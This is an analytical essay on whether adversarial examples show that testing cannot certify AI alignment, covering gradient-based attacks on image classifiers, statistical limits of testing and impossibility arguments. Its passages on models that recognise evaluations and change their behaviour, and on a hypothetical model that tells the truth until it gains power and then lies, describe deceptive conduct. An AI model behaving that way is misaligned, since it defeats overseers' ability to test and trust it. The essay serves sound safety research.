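# How strongly adversarial examples support the claim that alignment cannot be certified by testing

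## What adversarial examples are and what certifying alignment by testing would mean

An adversarial example is an input found by searching for something that a machine-learning system will get wrong but a person would judge easily. The best-known examples are altered photographs. A program that correctly names the animal in a picture will name a different one, with high confidence, after the pixels are changed too slightly for anyone to notice. Researchers have studied such inputs intensively since 2013. Some want to protect systems such as spam filters from attackers. Others aren't concerned with attackers and search for these inputs to learn how badly a system can behave.

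That second interest links adversarial examples to AI alignment, which means that an AI system pursues what its developers and users intend. Developers judge alignment largely by testing a model in many situations and observing what it does. Some researchers take adversarial examples as a warning that a system could pass every such test and still do something disastrous on an input nobody tried. Others reply that misreading a picture is little evidence about a system's goals. Assessing that dispute requires understanding what went wrong with the image classifiers and what a test would have to show to certify alignment.

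### How a classifier learns and how researchers score it

A classifier sorts inputs into a fixed list of labels. An image classifier receives a picture as a row of numbers, one for each pixel and color, and returns a probability for each label. Its output depends on its parameters, which are adjustable numbers, often many millions of them. To set them, developers collect pictures with known labels and choose a loss function, a measure of error that is large when the model gives the correct label a low probability. The gradient of the loss gives, for each parameter, whether a small increase would raise or lower the error, and how steeply. During training, developers compute this gradient on a batch of pictures, move every parameter a little in the direction that lowers the error, and repeat with the next batch.

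A model could do well on its training pictures by memorizing them, so developers hold back a test set that they don't use in training. Clean accuracy is the share of these unaltered test pictures that the model gets right. If the test pictures come from the same source as the pictures the model will meet in use, its accuracy in use should be about the same. If the sources differ, which researchers call distribution shift, its accuracy in use may differ from its clean accuracy.

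### The discovery of 2013 and the shortcut of 2014

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, studied how a network classifies images that are almost identical to one it already classifies correctly. The usual assumption was that the label would stay the same, since a tiny change to an image does not change what it shows. Given an image x and a wrong label, they searched for the smallest change r that would make the network give x + r that label, while keeping every pixel between 0 and 1. This problem is hard to solve exactly, so they approximated it with a standard optimization routine that kept r small while lowering the network's loss on the wrong label.

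The search succeeded on every image tried, in all the networks studied, from small digit readers to AlexNet, a prominent photograph classifier of the time. In one example, AlexNet labeled every photograph in a randomly chosen set "ostrich" after changes that left each almost indistinguishable from its original.

The clearest figures come from MNIST, a collection of small grayscale images of handwritten digits. One network made no errors on its training digits and misclassified 1.54% of test digits. Perturbations (the changes that turn ordinary inputs into adversarial examples) averaging 0.065 per pixel reduced its accuracy on the training digits to zero. Random noise about fifteen times as strong made digits hard for a person to read, but the network still labeled 51% of them correctly.

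Adversarial examples built against one network also fooled others. Szegedy and colleagues split the training digits into two halves and trained separate networks on each. They then took adversarial examples built against a network from one half, enlarged the perturbations somewhat, and gave them to a network from the other half, which misread 43% of them. Random noise of the same strength produced an error rate of 2.7%. To explain how networks with this weakness could still score well on tests, they suggested that adversarial inputs are so improbable that a test set almost never contains one.

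Running an optimizer afresh for every image was expensive. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, replaced it with a single step. Training holds the picture fixed and moves the parameters so that the error falls. Their method holds the parameters fixed and moves the pixels so that the error rises. In symbols, the perturbation is

η = ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y)),

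where J is the loss, θ the parameters, x the picture and y its correct label. The symbol ∇ₓ stands for the gradient with respect to the pixels. The sign function keeps only the direction of each entry, so every pixel value moves up or down by the same small amount ε. The computation that training already relies on supplies the gradient. As the 2024 forum essay *Ironing Out the Squiggles* puts the point, what makes a model easy to adjust to a picture also makes a picture easy to adjust against the model.

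Goodfellow and colleagues explained why so slight a change could matter by using a linear model, which multiplies each input number by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose the picture has n numbers and the weights have an average magnitude of m. If every number moves by ε in the direction that raises the sum, the sum rises by ε·m·n. A common format for photographs has 150,528 numbers. If ε is 0.007 and m is 0.01, each number adds 0.00007 on average, and the sum rises by more than 10. No single pixel changes visibly, but all the changes raise the sum. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks, though not linear overall, behave linearly enough for the same thing to happen.

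Their demonstration became the standard illustration of the subject. A network called GoogLeNet labeled a photograph of a panda "panda" with 57.7% confidence, according to the review *Adversarial Examples* (2018). After one step with ε at 0.007, the network labeled it "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence. A step of that size corresponds to the smallest difference an 8-bit image file can record. On MNIST, Goodfellow and colleagues allowed a much larger step of 0.25. One type of network misread about 1% of the ordinary test digits but 89.4% of the altered ones, the latter with an average confidence of 97.6%.

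### Perturbation size and robust accuracy

If a search could change the image without limit, it could paint a gibbon over the panda, and "gibbon" would then be the correct label. Researchers therefore cap the size of the perturbation, most commonly by limiting how much any single pixel value may change. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) explains that researchers who use a cap assume that changes below it don't alter the true label. The cap replaces a person's judgment of each image, because a program can't consult a person thousands of times a second.

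Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model gets right under every perturbation up to a stated size. In CIFAR-10, a collection of small color photographs in ten classes, each picture consists of 3,072 numbers from 0 to 255, and the usual cap lets each number change by at most 8. A picture therefore has up to about 10^3,780 permitted versions, so nobody can check them all. Evaluators instead run strong attacks and count a picture as robust if every attack fails. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, point out that the result is only an upper bound on robust accuracy, because a better attack may succeed where the known ones failed.

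A supplementary table in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) shows how a classifier's measured robustness can depend on the attack used to test it. One classifier of everyday photographs had an accuracy of 75.0% on unaltered pictures. Its accuracy was 56.1% under an attack that repeats the gradient step many times, and 53.6% on the same 1,000 pictures under AutoAttack, a standard battery of four attack methods.

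Clean and robust accuracy can differ widely. Salvatore and colleagues describe an ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network with a clean accuracy of 94.78% and a robust accuracy of 0%. Adversarial training, which means finding inputs on which a model fails and training the model on them, narrows the gap but lowers clean accuracy. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) compared 186 models trained this way with ordinary ones. The most robust CIFAR-10 model among them reached 75.28% robust accuracy and 93.6% clean accuracy, while the best ordinary model had a clean accuracy of 99.5%.

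### From labels to alignment

OpenAI's *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples* (2017) was an early work connecting adversarial examples to AI safety. It argues that defense is hard because it requires good outputs "for every possible input", and that the failures show even simple algorithms can behave very differently from what their designers intend. Alignment concerns the same gap between intention and behavior, in systems that give advice, write software and carry out tasks on their own.

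Definitions of alignment differ in how much they require. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, takes alignment to mean that a system's objectives and behavior stay acceptably compatible with human values even under attack, under distribution shift and in the worst case. A system that behaves well only on ordinary inputs would not qualify. A looser definition would count a system as aligned if it tries to do what its developers intend, even if it sometimes makes mistakes. It would reserve "misaligned" for goal misalignment, in which a system understands its situation but pursues something its developers did not intend. Whether the panda network's mistake has any bearing on goals is disputed.

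An alignment evaluation is a finite set of tests used to judge a system's alignment from its observed behavior. Anthropic's evaluation of its language model Claude Opus 4.6, for example, included tests for reward hacking (earning a high score by exploiting a flaw in the task), the capability to sabotage, and evaluation awareness (recognizing that it is probably in a test). In *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) explains that a hypothesis about a system's alignment specifies what the system would do in every possible interaction, whereas an evaluation observes a finite number of them. Santos-Grueiro therefore treats such tests as filters that can catch violations, not as certification.

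Certification is a justified guarantee that a system has a stated property over a stated range of inputs, not just evidence that it probably does. In practice, people use the word for guarantees of very different strengths.

In the strictest sense, certification means a mathematical proof that covers every input in the range. *No Certificate for Alignment* (Agarwal, 2026) uses this sense when discussing formal certification. Szegedy and colleagues had already sketched how such a proof could work for image classifiers. One calculates the largest factor by which each layer of the network can stretch the difference between two inputs, then multiplies these factors together. If the product is small enough, this proves, without any testing, that no perturbation below a certain size can change the label.

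A statistical certificate bounds how often a system fails. If an evaluator tests a system on 3,000 cases drawn at random from those it will meet and finds no failures, the evaluator can state with 95% confidence that the system fails on fewer than about one case in a thousand. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) defines such certificates for AI agents that work through tasks in several stages. Each certificate consists of a lower bound on the probability that all stages succeed, a list of the assumptions behind the bound, and a scope, which specifies the mix of tasks, the model versions and how the agents are connected. A certificate does not apply outside its scope, so an upgraded model needs a new one.

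Certifying can also mean deciding that the evidence is sufficient, as regulators and developers do. Before an aircraft part or a medical device goes into service, Navaie notes, its makers must demonstrate that specific failures will not occur at unacceptable rates across the conditions of use. In commercial aviation, the design target for catastrophic failures is below one in a billion per flight-hour. AI developers make a comparable decision with fewer numbers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 states that the company had assessed an earlier model, Claude Fable 5, as posing "very low alignment risk", and reports no new concerning alignment properties in Opus 5. Such a decision may rest on proofs, measured rates, expert judgment or a mixture.

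Whatever certification means, someone must first state the property to be certified. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) separates defining a system's purpose from verifying that the system fulfills it. For a photograph, the standard is the label a person would give it. It is much harder to write down what developers and users intend across everything a general-purpose system might do.

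### Average case, worst case and failures that nobody can undo

Clean accuracy measures average performance, because every test input counts equally and a few failures barely change the score. A worst-case measure depends only on the most damaging input in the range. Robust accuracy combines the two by taking the worst perturbation of each picture and then averaging over pictures. A worst-case failure in alignment is the most harmful thing a system does on any possible input, however rare, and that input need not be close to any test input.

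A few hundred or a few thousand samples are enough to measure an average, but Carlini and colleagues stress that sampling does not work this way for a worst case. They give the example of a system that fails one time in a billion. A million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of distinguishing it from a system that never fails. An adversary who searches for the failure may find it, so attacks are useful even to people who expect no attacker. *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (2023) remarks that one may want to know how a self-driving car copes with the worst situation on the road without believing that anyone would try to crash it.

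How much a rare failure matters depends on whether someone can correct it. A system that fails once in a million uses will fail about a thousand times over a billion requests. If each failure is a misdirected letter, someone can send the letter again, and the operator can weigh the thousand errors against the benefit of all the other letters. The average failure rate is then enough to judge the system by, and each failure helps to improve the next version. If a single failure would do irreparable harm on a large scale, the operator needs to know the chance of at least one failure, which over a billion requests is practically 100%.

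Navaie argues that a success rate of 99.9% would be excellent in most AI research, but in alignment the remaining 0.1% could include a catastrophe. Nobody can ethically test a system until it fails that badly, so the burden of proof falls on whoever claims the system is safe. Even so, aviation requires only that catastrophes be extremely rare, not impossible. Navaie offers aviation's one-in-a-billion target only as an analogy, because alignment lacks the records of past failures and the well-defined failure modes that would make such a number meaningful.

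How strongly do adversarial examples support the claim that testing cannot certify an AI system's alignment? How much of that claim could be justified on other grounds if nobody had ever found an adversarial example?

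## The argument from adversarial examples, step by step

Researchers who cite adversarial examples as a warning about alignment tend to state part of the argument and leave the rest to the reader. In full, it has five premises:

1. Systems with near-perfect test scores fail badly on some inputs.
2. Their test scores gave no sign of these failures.
3. The same holds for alignment evaluations: a system can pass them all and still behave very badly on some input, with nothing in its results to show it.
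4. Something in deployment will bring the system to such an input.
5. One such failure can be catastrophic.

The conclusion is that passing its evaluations does not certify a system as aligned.

### Support for the five premises

Image classifiers leave no doubt that high-scoring systems can fail badly, and they show almost as clearly that the scores did not reveal this weakness. DeepMind (2019) notes that standard tests measure average performance, not worst-case performance. A less robust network can even score higher on unaltered images. The ordinary CIFAR-10 network that Salvatore and colleagues describe is slightly more accurate on such images than the most robust network in Bunzel's comparison, but attacks defeat the ordinary network on every image.

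The third premise extends the argument from image classification to alignment. In *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, Evan Hubinger describes the case that worries alignment researchers, in which an advanced system performs well on its training data but would behave unacceptably on some input once deployed. The panda photograph fits that pattern, but the network only mislabeled an image. For the premise to hold, the same pattern must occur in the behavior that alignment evaluations examine, such as deception or sabotage.

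Navaie lists adversarial examples alongside studies of deceptive language models as evidence that AI systems may behave adversarially or mask their faults. These are different phenomena, since the panda network was not hiding anything, but Santos-Grueiro gives a reason to group them. A model may behave differently under test because it is fragile and relies on some feature that tests happen to share, or because it strategically pursues one objective under test and another elsewhere. An evaluator who sees only the test results cannot tell which is the case. The cause does not affect whether a test can detect the problem, though it greatly affects what the system does next.

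Some evidence for the third premise is unrelated to adversarial examples and concerns behavior that has no counterpart in image classifiers. AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, a press release for a review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, states that some models can now distinguish an evaluation from real use and change their behavior accordingly.

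The premise about deployment is harder to support than it looks. Szegedy and colleagues suggested that tests miss adversarial inputs because such inputs are extremely improbable. If so, they should almost never appear in ordinary use either, as long as those inputs come from the same source as the test inputs. The argument therefore needs either a reason to expect failing inputs to be more common in deployment than in testing, or a deployment so large that even very rare inputs turn up.

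In *Ironing Out the Squiggles*, Zack Davis proposes that search could lead a system to rare errors. Suppose an AI system judges whether an action looks good using a learned function that is right virtually all the time on natural inputs. If the system searches an enormous number of possible actions for the one with the highest rating, it may settle on an unnatural action that the function badly overrates. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) argues instead that rare failures add up over a very large number of uses, and that a system able to copy itself might spread a single failure to many others.

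Whether one failure can be catastrophic depends partly on what the system controls. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems*, an essay by researchers at the safety organization FAR AI, argues that powerful future systems are likely to remain vulnerable to adversarial attacks. But it grants that an aligned system with this weakness would not necessarily be dangerous, especially if it could improve itself enough to remove the weakness. The essay mainly warns about the auxiliary models that developers use to train and check the system, because errors in those models could affect what the system learns to pursue.

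The number of premises the argument needs depends on what certification means. If it means a proof covering every input, the first three are enough, because a single undetected failing input defeats such a proof. A statistical certificate can tolerate rare failures as long as the inputs in use resemble the test cases, so the premise about deployment is the one that threatens it. A developer deciding whether the evidence is good enough for release has to consider all five, because a failure that never occurs or does little harm is a poor reason to hold a system back.

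### Adversarial examples as a counterexample

People who make this argument differ in how much they claim. The most modest claim is that adversarial examples show we can't validly infer from a system's high test scores, however high, that there are no inputs on which it fails badly. One verified exception is enough to show this, and Szegedy and colleagues reported many in 2013. The inference would still be invalid even if every future network were perfectly robust.

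A developer could still defend a narrower rule, for instance that no language model that passes a thorough alignment evaluation will sabotage its operator's work. Refuting that rule would take a language model that passed the evaluation and then committed sabotage, so a misclassified panda doesn't refute it. The developer could also claim only that passing makes sabotage unlikely, which a single exception wouldn't contradict.

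### Adversarial examples as a pattern

The inductive version is that trained networks generally have hidden failures of this kind, so the next one probably will too. It needs evidence from many kinds of system, few exceptions, and some reason to expect future systems to resemble past ones.

The FAR AI essay cites successful attacks on language models, programs that analyze graphs, robot controllers and Go programs that play better than any human. FAR AI knew of no machine-learning system for a non-trivial task that had withstood a well-resourced attack. Its researchers had chosen Go because they expected an unusually hard target. Go programs are built to beat an opponent, so resistance to adversaries is their central design goal, and they look ahead through possible moves before choosing one. The researchers still found a way to beat one. This result supports the induction more than another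 broken image classifier does, because the prediction that the program would be vulnerable could easily have failed. Nicholas Carlini, who has spent years attacking machine-learning systems, presents the field's history to alignment researchers as a cautionary tale in *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*.

The induction has two weaknesses. First, in most of the cases a system misjudges something, such as a picture or a board position, so predicting hidden alignment failures from them extends the pattern to a new kind of failure. Second, the cases are not independent. Adversarial examples built against one network often fool others, so a hundred vulnerable image classifiers are much weaker evidence than a hundred unrelated vulnerable systems would be.

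Davis argues that specially constructed images matter even if a classifier works on the ones it will naturally meet, partly because many applications have to handle inputs from people they can't trust. The more important reason is "our lack of understanding of the systems we're building", which is a problem whether or not an attacker ever appears. In Davis's interpretation, a machine trained to recognize birds has learned "a squiggly alien set in imagespace" that includes many obvious non-birds and leaves out many obvious birds. The high test score established only that this set and the set of real birds nearly coincide among natural photographs, but the developers took it as evidence that the machine had learned what a bird looks like.

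Davis recalls a disagreement from 2018, when Eliezer Yudkowsky predicted that more computing power would not remove the squiggles and Paul Christiano thought that adversarial training of large enough models probably would. Davis tentatively leans toward Christiano's view and doesn't conclude that the problem is permanent. The essay therefore supports a claim about what networks have learned so far well, but gives little support to the claim that no test could ever suffice.

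### The claim that no testing could ever suffice

Marcus Arvan, a philosopher at the University of Tampa, does make the impossibility claim in *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals* (2025), an opinion article for *Scientific American*. He argues that people can give a language model any prompt they can think of and place it in endlessly many situations, so any evidence researchers collect comes from a "tiny subset" of them. Researchers cannot test some of the most important situations directly. For example, no language model has ever had power over humanity, so researchers can only simulate that situation and hope that the results carry over.

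Arvan illustrates the problem with two rules a model might have learned. One is to tell humans the truth. The other is to tell them the truth until it gains power over them at midnight on January 1, 2026, and then lie to pursue its own goals. Every observation before then fits both rules equally well. That date has passed, but the example works with any future date.

The argument has the same structure as Nelson Goodman's puzzle about emeralds. All the emeralds anyone has observed are green. They are also "grue", meaning green if already observed and blue otherwise. The observations fit both descriptions, yet everyone expects the next emerald to be green. If a rival rule that fits the data were enough to make knowledge impossible, nobody could know that the next emerald will be green or that a century-old bridge will hold tomorrow. Arvan's argument therefore needs a reason to take the rival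 rule more seriously for language models than for emeralds. Arvan's reason is that these models can recognize tests, and a system with misaligned goals would do best to hide those goals.

Adversarial examples are another reason, because they show that training does produce functions that agree with the intended one on nearly all the test data and depart from it elsewhere. Researchers can alter a photo of a panda in seconds so that a classifier mislabels it, whereas nobody has ever found a grue emerald. The gap that Arvan describes as a logical possibility occurs routinely in image classification. This answers the objection that the rival rules are only a philosopher's invention, but it doesn't prove Arvan's conclusion.

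The formal impossibility results have a similar structure. Agarwal imagines a system that receives a number between 0 and 1 and outputs yes if the number is above a fixed threshold. The system counts as aligned if it outputs yes for at least 95% of the range, so a system with a threshold of 0.04 is aligned and one with a threshold of 0.06 is misaligned. The two systems differ only on numbers between 0.04 and 0.06, and a tester who tries only numbers outside that interval can't tell them apart. A tester who knew where to look could distinguish them with a single test at 0.05. Agarwal's general proof rules this out by assuming that for any finite set of test inputs, there exist an aligned system and a misaligned one that respond identically to all of them.

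Accepting that assumption means accepting most of the conclusion. The assumption is reasonable if alignment covers an open-ended range of situations, and Agarwal states that the result doesn't apply to definitions confined to a fixed set of tests. But the result concerns which systems could exist and doesn't establish how often training produces the misaligned twin. Santos-Grueiro presents a related theorem as conditional, not as a universal impossibility result.

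Gumbau Mezquita (2026) reaches a broader conclusion using theorems of Rice and Gödel about what algorithms can decide and what formal systems can prove. The paper concludes that no algorithm can certify the safe behavior of a highly expressive general AI while never erring, never rejecting a safe system and finishing in a practical amount of time. The derivation does not use adversarial examples.

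Großmann draws on this kind of result, including Agarwal's, but makes a more qualified claim. Großmann argues that even if people agreed on exactly what an AI system should do, it would generally be infeasible to build or certify a system that does it across open-ended conditions of use. Checking even simple properties of common neural networks is computationally hard in the worst case, monitors miss some harmful behavior, and training uses a finite number of examples. Großmann accepts that developers can achieve narrow, well-specified goals under restricted conditions, and that worst-case hardness doesn't make every system hard to verify. But Großmann thinks the worst case matters because a general guarantee has to cover rare and difficult cases too.

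Großmann also considers the reply that approximate alignment may be good enough, and agrees for many applications, but warns that rare failures can add up, spread, and grow under competitive pressure. This reply moves the dispute from logic back to empirical questions about how rare failures are in deployment and what happens when one occurs. *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human–AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2026) reports a related result that when the range of tasks is large and the number of samples is finite, the samples systematically under-cover rare situations with high losses. Nayebi therefore recommends concentrating oversight where safety is most at stake instead of spreading it evenly.

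An impossibility claim needs a valid proof and assumptions that fit real systems. Adversarial examples cannot replace the proof, because no number of past failures rules out a better test in the future.

### How much adversarial examples should change anyone's mind

An observation supports a hypothesis to the extent that it was more likely if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. Take two hypotheses about alignment in the practical sense. On one, a thorough evaluation can give good enough grounds for relying on an AI system. On the other, it can't. Bayes' rule says how the discovery of adversarial examples should change the odds between them:

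odds afterwards = odds beforehand × (probability of the discovery if testing can't certify alignment ÷ probability of the discovery if it can).

The fraction is called the likelihood ratio. A ratio of 1 leaves the belief unchanged. The numbers below are invented to illustrate the rule, and each row starts from a 50% belief that testing can't certify alignment.

| Observation | Probability if testing can't certify | Probability if testing can certify | Likelihood ratio | Belief afterwards |
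|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial examples, if they were likely either way | 95% | 80% | 1.19 | 54% |
| Adversarial examples, if they would be surprising where testing works | 95% | 10% | 9.5 | 90% |
| A model that passed thorough alignment evaluations later pursues a harmful goal | 50% | 5% | 10 | 91% |

Someone who starts out 20% confident that testing cannot certify alignment would end at 23% in the first row and 70% in the second. The rows differ only in how surprising the discovery would have been if testing could certify alignment.

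There are good reasons to think adversarial examples would not have been very surprising even if alignment could be certified by testing. Davis discusses two explanations of them, and neither involves a system's goals. One is that classifiers rely on fine patterns in the pixels that people don't notice but that help predict the label. The other is that in spaces with very many dimensions, drawing a boundary exactly right is far harder than being right almost everywhere. Both would apply to a vision system whose goals were perfectly good and easy to test.

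Evidence from human vision supports the same conclusion. Davis describes an experiment in which Guy Gaziv, Michael Lee and James DiCarlo first trained image classifiers to resist small perturbations, then searched for somewhat larger ones that would still change the classifiers' answers. These also changed what people reported seeing when they viewed the pictures for up to 0.8 seconds. The perturbations measured up to 30 on a scale where two photographs in the collection typically differ by about 130. Random changes of size 30 did not affect people's answers. If human perception has such weak points too, finding them in a network gives little evidence about whether anyone can test its alignment.

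A defender of the argument can reply that alignment would most plausibly be testable if networks generalized much as people expect them to. Adversarial examples would then be less likely, and ordinary image classifiers turned out to be far more fragile than people expected. This reply would raise the ratio above the 1.19 in the first row, but it is hard to see how the ratio could reach 9.5 unless misclassifying an image and pursuing the wrong goal have a common cause.

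Finding more vulnerable classifiers adds less evidence than it would if the findings were independent. Ten independent discoveries, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.19, would together raise a belief from 50% to about 85%. But once someone knows that one image classifier is vulnerable, the next is almost certain to be vulnerable too, whether or not testing can certify alignment, so its ratio is close to 1. The discovery in the table's last row is much less likely than an adversarial example, even if testing can't certify alignment. It would still be far stronger evidence that testing can't, because it would be even less likely if testing could.

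## Why ordinary test samples miss the inputs on which a system fails

An evaluator who has seen no failures still knows something about how often they occur. Suppose a system fails on a share p of the situations it will meet, and the evaluator draws n of those situations at random. The chance that the system passes all n tests is (1 − p)^n. To be 95% confident, the evaluator rules out every value of p that would make such a clean record less than 5% likely. The largest value left solves

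(1 − p)^n = 0.05,

and for large n the solution is very close to 3/n.

| Tests passed without a failure | Highest failure rate not ruled out | Failures a day at that rate, with a billion uses a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 in 1,000 | 3 million |
| 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 | 300,000 |
| 1 million | 3 in 1 million | 3,000 |
| 3 billion | 1 in 1 billion | 1 |

Language model evaluations belong near the top of this table. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) write in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that typical test sets contain hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models receive billions a day.

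The right-hand column gives an upper limit, not an estimate. A system that has passed 10,000 tests may fail 300,000 times a day or never, and the test results don't show which.

If even one failure would be a catastrophe, the requirement is far stricter. When the probability p of failure on each use is small, the chance of at least one failure over N uses in deployment is about p × N. Keeping that chance below 5% requires p to be below 0.05/N, and showing this by testing alone requires about 60 × N tests, all without a failure.

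### What software engineers concluded in 1993

In 1993, Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini, and separately Ricky Butler and George Finelli, published papers arguing that testing alone cannot show that safety-critical software has the extreme reliability aviation demands. To support a claim of less than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight-hours, a tester would need three billion hours without one, which is about 340,000 years. Running a thousand copies at once would still take more than three centuries.

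Littlewood and Strigini's rule of thumb is that after t hours without a failure, and with no other evidence, the odds are about even that the next t hours will also pass without one. Butler and Finelli considered getting around the problem by having separate teams write several versions of a program and letting the versions vote. If three versions failed independently, each once in a thousand hours, all three would fail in the same hour only once in a billion hours. But showing that they fail independently takes about as much testing as the original claim did. One reason to doubt that neural networks fail independently is that adversarial examples built against one often fool others.

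Aviation gets past this limit by relying on other evidence, such as how engineers designed and reviewed the software. Developers of neural networks have less of this evidence, because training sets the parameters, rather than engineers choosing them for reasons a reviewer could check. Their advantage over aircraft makers is that a test of three billion queries is conceivable, since a popular model receives that many in a few days. But someone would still have to judge the answers, and an automatic judge with a false alarm rate of one in a thousand would wrongly flag about three million.

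All these figures assume that test inputs come from the same distribution as inputs in deployment. Jones and colleagues point out that people use models in new settings and that adversaries adapt their queries to the model. A model that behaves differently when it detects a test would also break the assumption.

None of this depends on adversarial examples. It would limit the testing of any system, including one that had no hidden failures at all.

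### Why a search finds what random trials miss

Adversarial examples show that image classifiers do fail on inputs that ordinary test samples miss. A small calculation shows how one search step can find a failure that random trials would almost never hit.

Take a linear classifier for pictures of 3,072 numbers on a scale from 0 to 1. Each weight is 0.01 or −0.01, and the sign of the weighted total decides between two labels. Under the usual cap, an attacker may change each number by up to 8/255, or about 0.031. If every change pushes the total the same way, the total moves by

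3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255 ≈ 0.96.

Suppose a tester makes changes of the same size but decides by coin flip whether each number goes up or down. Most of the changes then cancel. A sum of random steps typically grows with the square root of their number, so the total moves by about

√3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255 ≈ 0.017.

The attacker's perturbation and the random one change every pixel value by the same amount, but the attacker's moves the score 55 times as far. If a picture's score is 0.48 from the boundary, the attacker can flip the label using half the permitted change. A random perturbation of the full permitted size, with each pixel's direction set by a coin toss, has less than a one in 10^166 chance of flipping it. A tester who relied on random noise would conclude that the classifier was stable.

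The larger the input, the more an attacker's change moves the score compared with a random one. The attacker's change moves it about three times as far when the input has ten numbers, and almost 400 times as far when it has the 150,528 numbers of a standard photograph.

Goodfellow and colleagues observed the same effect in real classifiers. A linear classifier trained to tell handwritten 3s from 7s misread 1.6% of ordinary digits. Changing each pixel by 0.25 in the worst direction raised its error rate to 99%. They also tried to protect a neural network by training it on digits with random noise of that size, but it still misread 86% to 90% of adversarial examples, about as many as a network trained without the noise. Training on adversarial examples instead reduced that error rate to 17.9%.

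The linear argument is an incomplete explanation of deep networks. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) measured how far networks depart from linearity around an input, and found significantly more departure in the adversarial direction than in a random one. Salvatore and colleagues add that attacks with many small steps work better than those with one large step, which the linear argument does not easily explain. But many small coordinated changes can also add up in a nonlinear network, as long as the attacker keeps recomputing the gradient.

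### Two spheres in 500 dimensions

Nobody can state exactly which photographs a classifier will be given, so an adversarial photograph might fall outside the range for which the developers promised good performance. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) avoided this difficulty in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* by inventing a task with a known source of inputs and a known correct answer.

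Each input is a list of 500 numbers, treated as a point in 500-dimensional space. Half the points lie on a sphere of radius 1 and half on a sphere of radius 1.3 with the same center. The classifier predicts which sphere a point is on. Gilmer and colleagues trained a network on 50 million points and tested it on 10 million new points from each sphere. It made no errors, so by the rule above its failure rate on each sphere is below about 3 in 10 million.

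They then searched for errors by starting from a random point and repeatedly moving it in the direction that raised the network's loss, putting it back on its own sphere after each step. The search found points that the network assigned to the wrong sphere. On the inner sphere, the nearest error was on average 0.18 from a randomly chosen point, while the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

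Each of these errors occurs on an ordinary input, which the test was as likely to draw as any other point on that sphere. The test result was accurate, since the network does fail extremely rarely, but it doesn't show whether failures exist or how close they are to inputs that the network gets right.

It seems odd that errors can be so rare and yet so close to everything. The reason is a property of spheres with many dimensions. Pick any point as the north pole, and almost all of the surface lies close to the equator. A cap around the pole can therefore hold a tiny share of the surface and still reach down nearly to the equator, so that most points are near its edge. Gilmer and colleagues proved that this limits every possible classifier on the task. If a classifier gets a share μ of the inner sphere wrong, the average distance to the nearest error can be at most about

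Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) / √D,

where D is the number of dimensions and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. With 500 dimensions and an error rate of 1%, the limit is about 0.10. With an error rate of one in a billion, it is about 0.27. A ten-million-fold improvement in the test score thus moves the nearest error less than three times as far away.

Gilmer and colleagues could see what had gone wrong inside a simpler network trained on the same task. Its boundary is always an ellipsoid, a stretched sphere with 500 axes, and it is perfect if every axis has a length between 1 and 1.3. After training on a million points, the network made no errors on 10 million points from each sphere, but well over half of its axes had the wrong length (the paper says 325 in one place and 394 in another). On a typical point the errors cancel, because some axes are too long and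 others too short. From the lengths, Gilmer and colleagues estimated that the network fails on at most one point in a hundred billion.

They also set this network to a perfect solution by hand and then continued training it. The average loss on test points fell further, which would have looked like improvement to anyone watching only the test score. But the worst-case loss rose quickly, and after 1,000 steps a search could find errors again.

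This strongly supports the premise that scores don't reveal such failures, but it doesn't show that the failures are inevitable. When the simpler network was trained on 50 million points instead of one million, it got every axis right and had no adversarial examples. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes a different method that yields a near-perfect classifier for the spheres even under attack. In tests with fewer than 100 dimensions, the search found no errors.

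The sphere geometry also explains less about real pictures. Gilmer and colleagues trained an ordinary network to read handwritten digits. It misread 0.7% of them, and the nearest error was on average a distance of 1.3 from a digit. They then constructed a hypothetical set of errors that covered 1% of digits but lay 6.59 away on average, so geometry alone would have allowed errors about five times as distant as the real ones. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, concludes that the sphere result is probably not enough to explain adversarial examples in practice.

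### How much a network accepts as a cat

Salvatore and colleagues also blame high dimensionality, but that of the network's concepts rather than that of the data. They define a label's perceptual manifold as the set of all possible pictures to which the network gives that label with more than 90% confidence. For "cat", this set includes photographs of cats and anything else that the network confidently classifies as a cat.

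To sample the set, they start from random colored noise and repeatedly adjust the pixels to raise the network's confidence in "cat", stopping once it passes 90%. From many such samples they estimate the set's dimension, which is roughly the number of independent directions in which its pictures vary. One of their two measures is

(λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …),

where each λ is the variance of the samples along one direction. If the samples vary equally in three directions and not at all in the others, the result is 3.

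Natural CIFAR-10 photographs of one class have a dimension of about 10 by this measure, and about 20 by a second measure based on distances between neighboring samples. For the ordinary CIFAR-10 network that attacks always defeat, the perceptual manifold has a dimension of about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072 by the first measure. The second measure gives at least 500, but it is known to underestimate high dimensions. The gap is wider for larger photographs, which have a dimension of about 20, while the manifold for a standard network has over 130,000 out of a possible 150,528. The figures are similar for CLIP, a model that matches pictures with descriptions, even when the description is a string of random letters.

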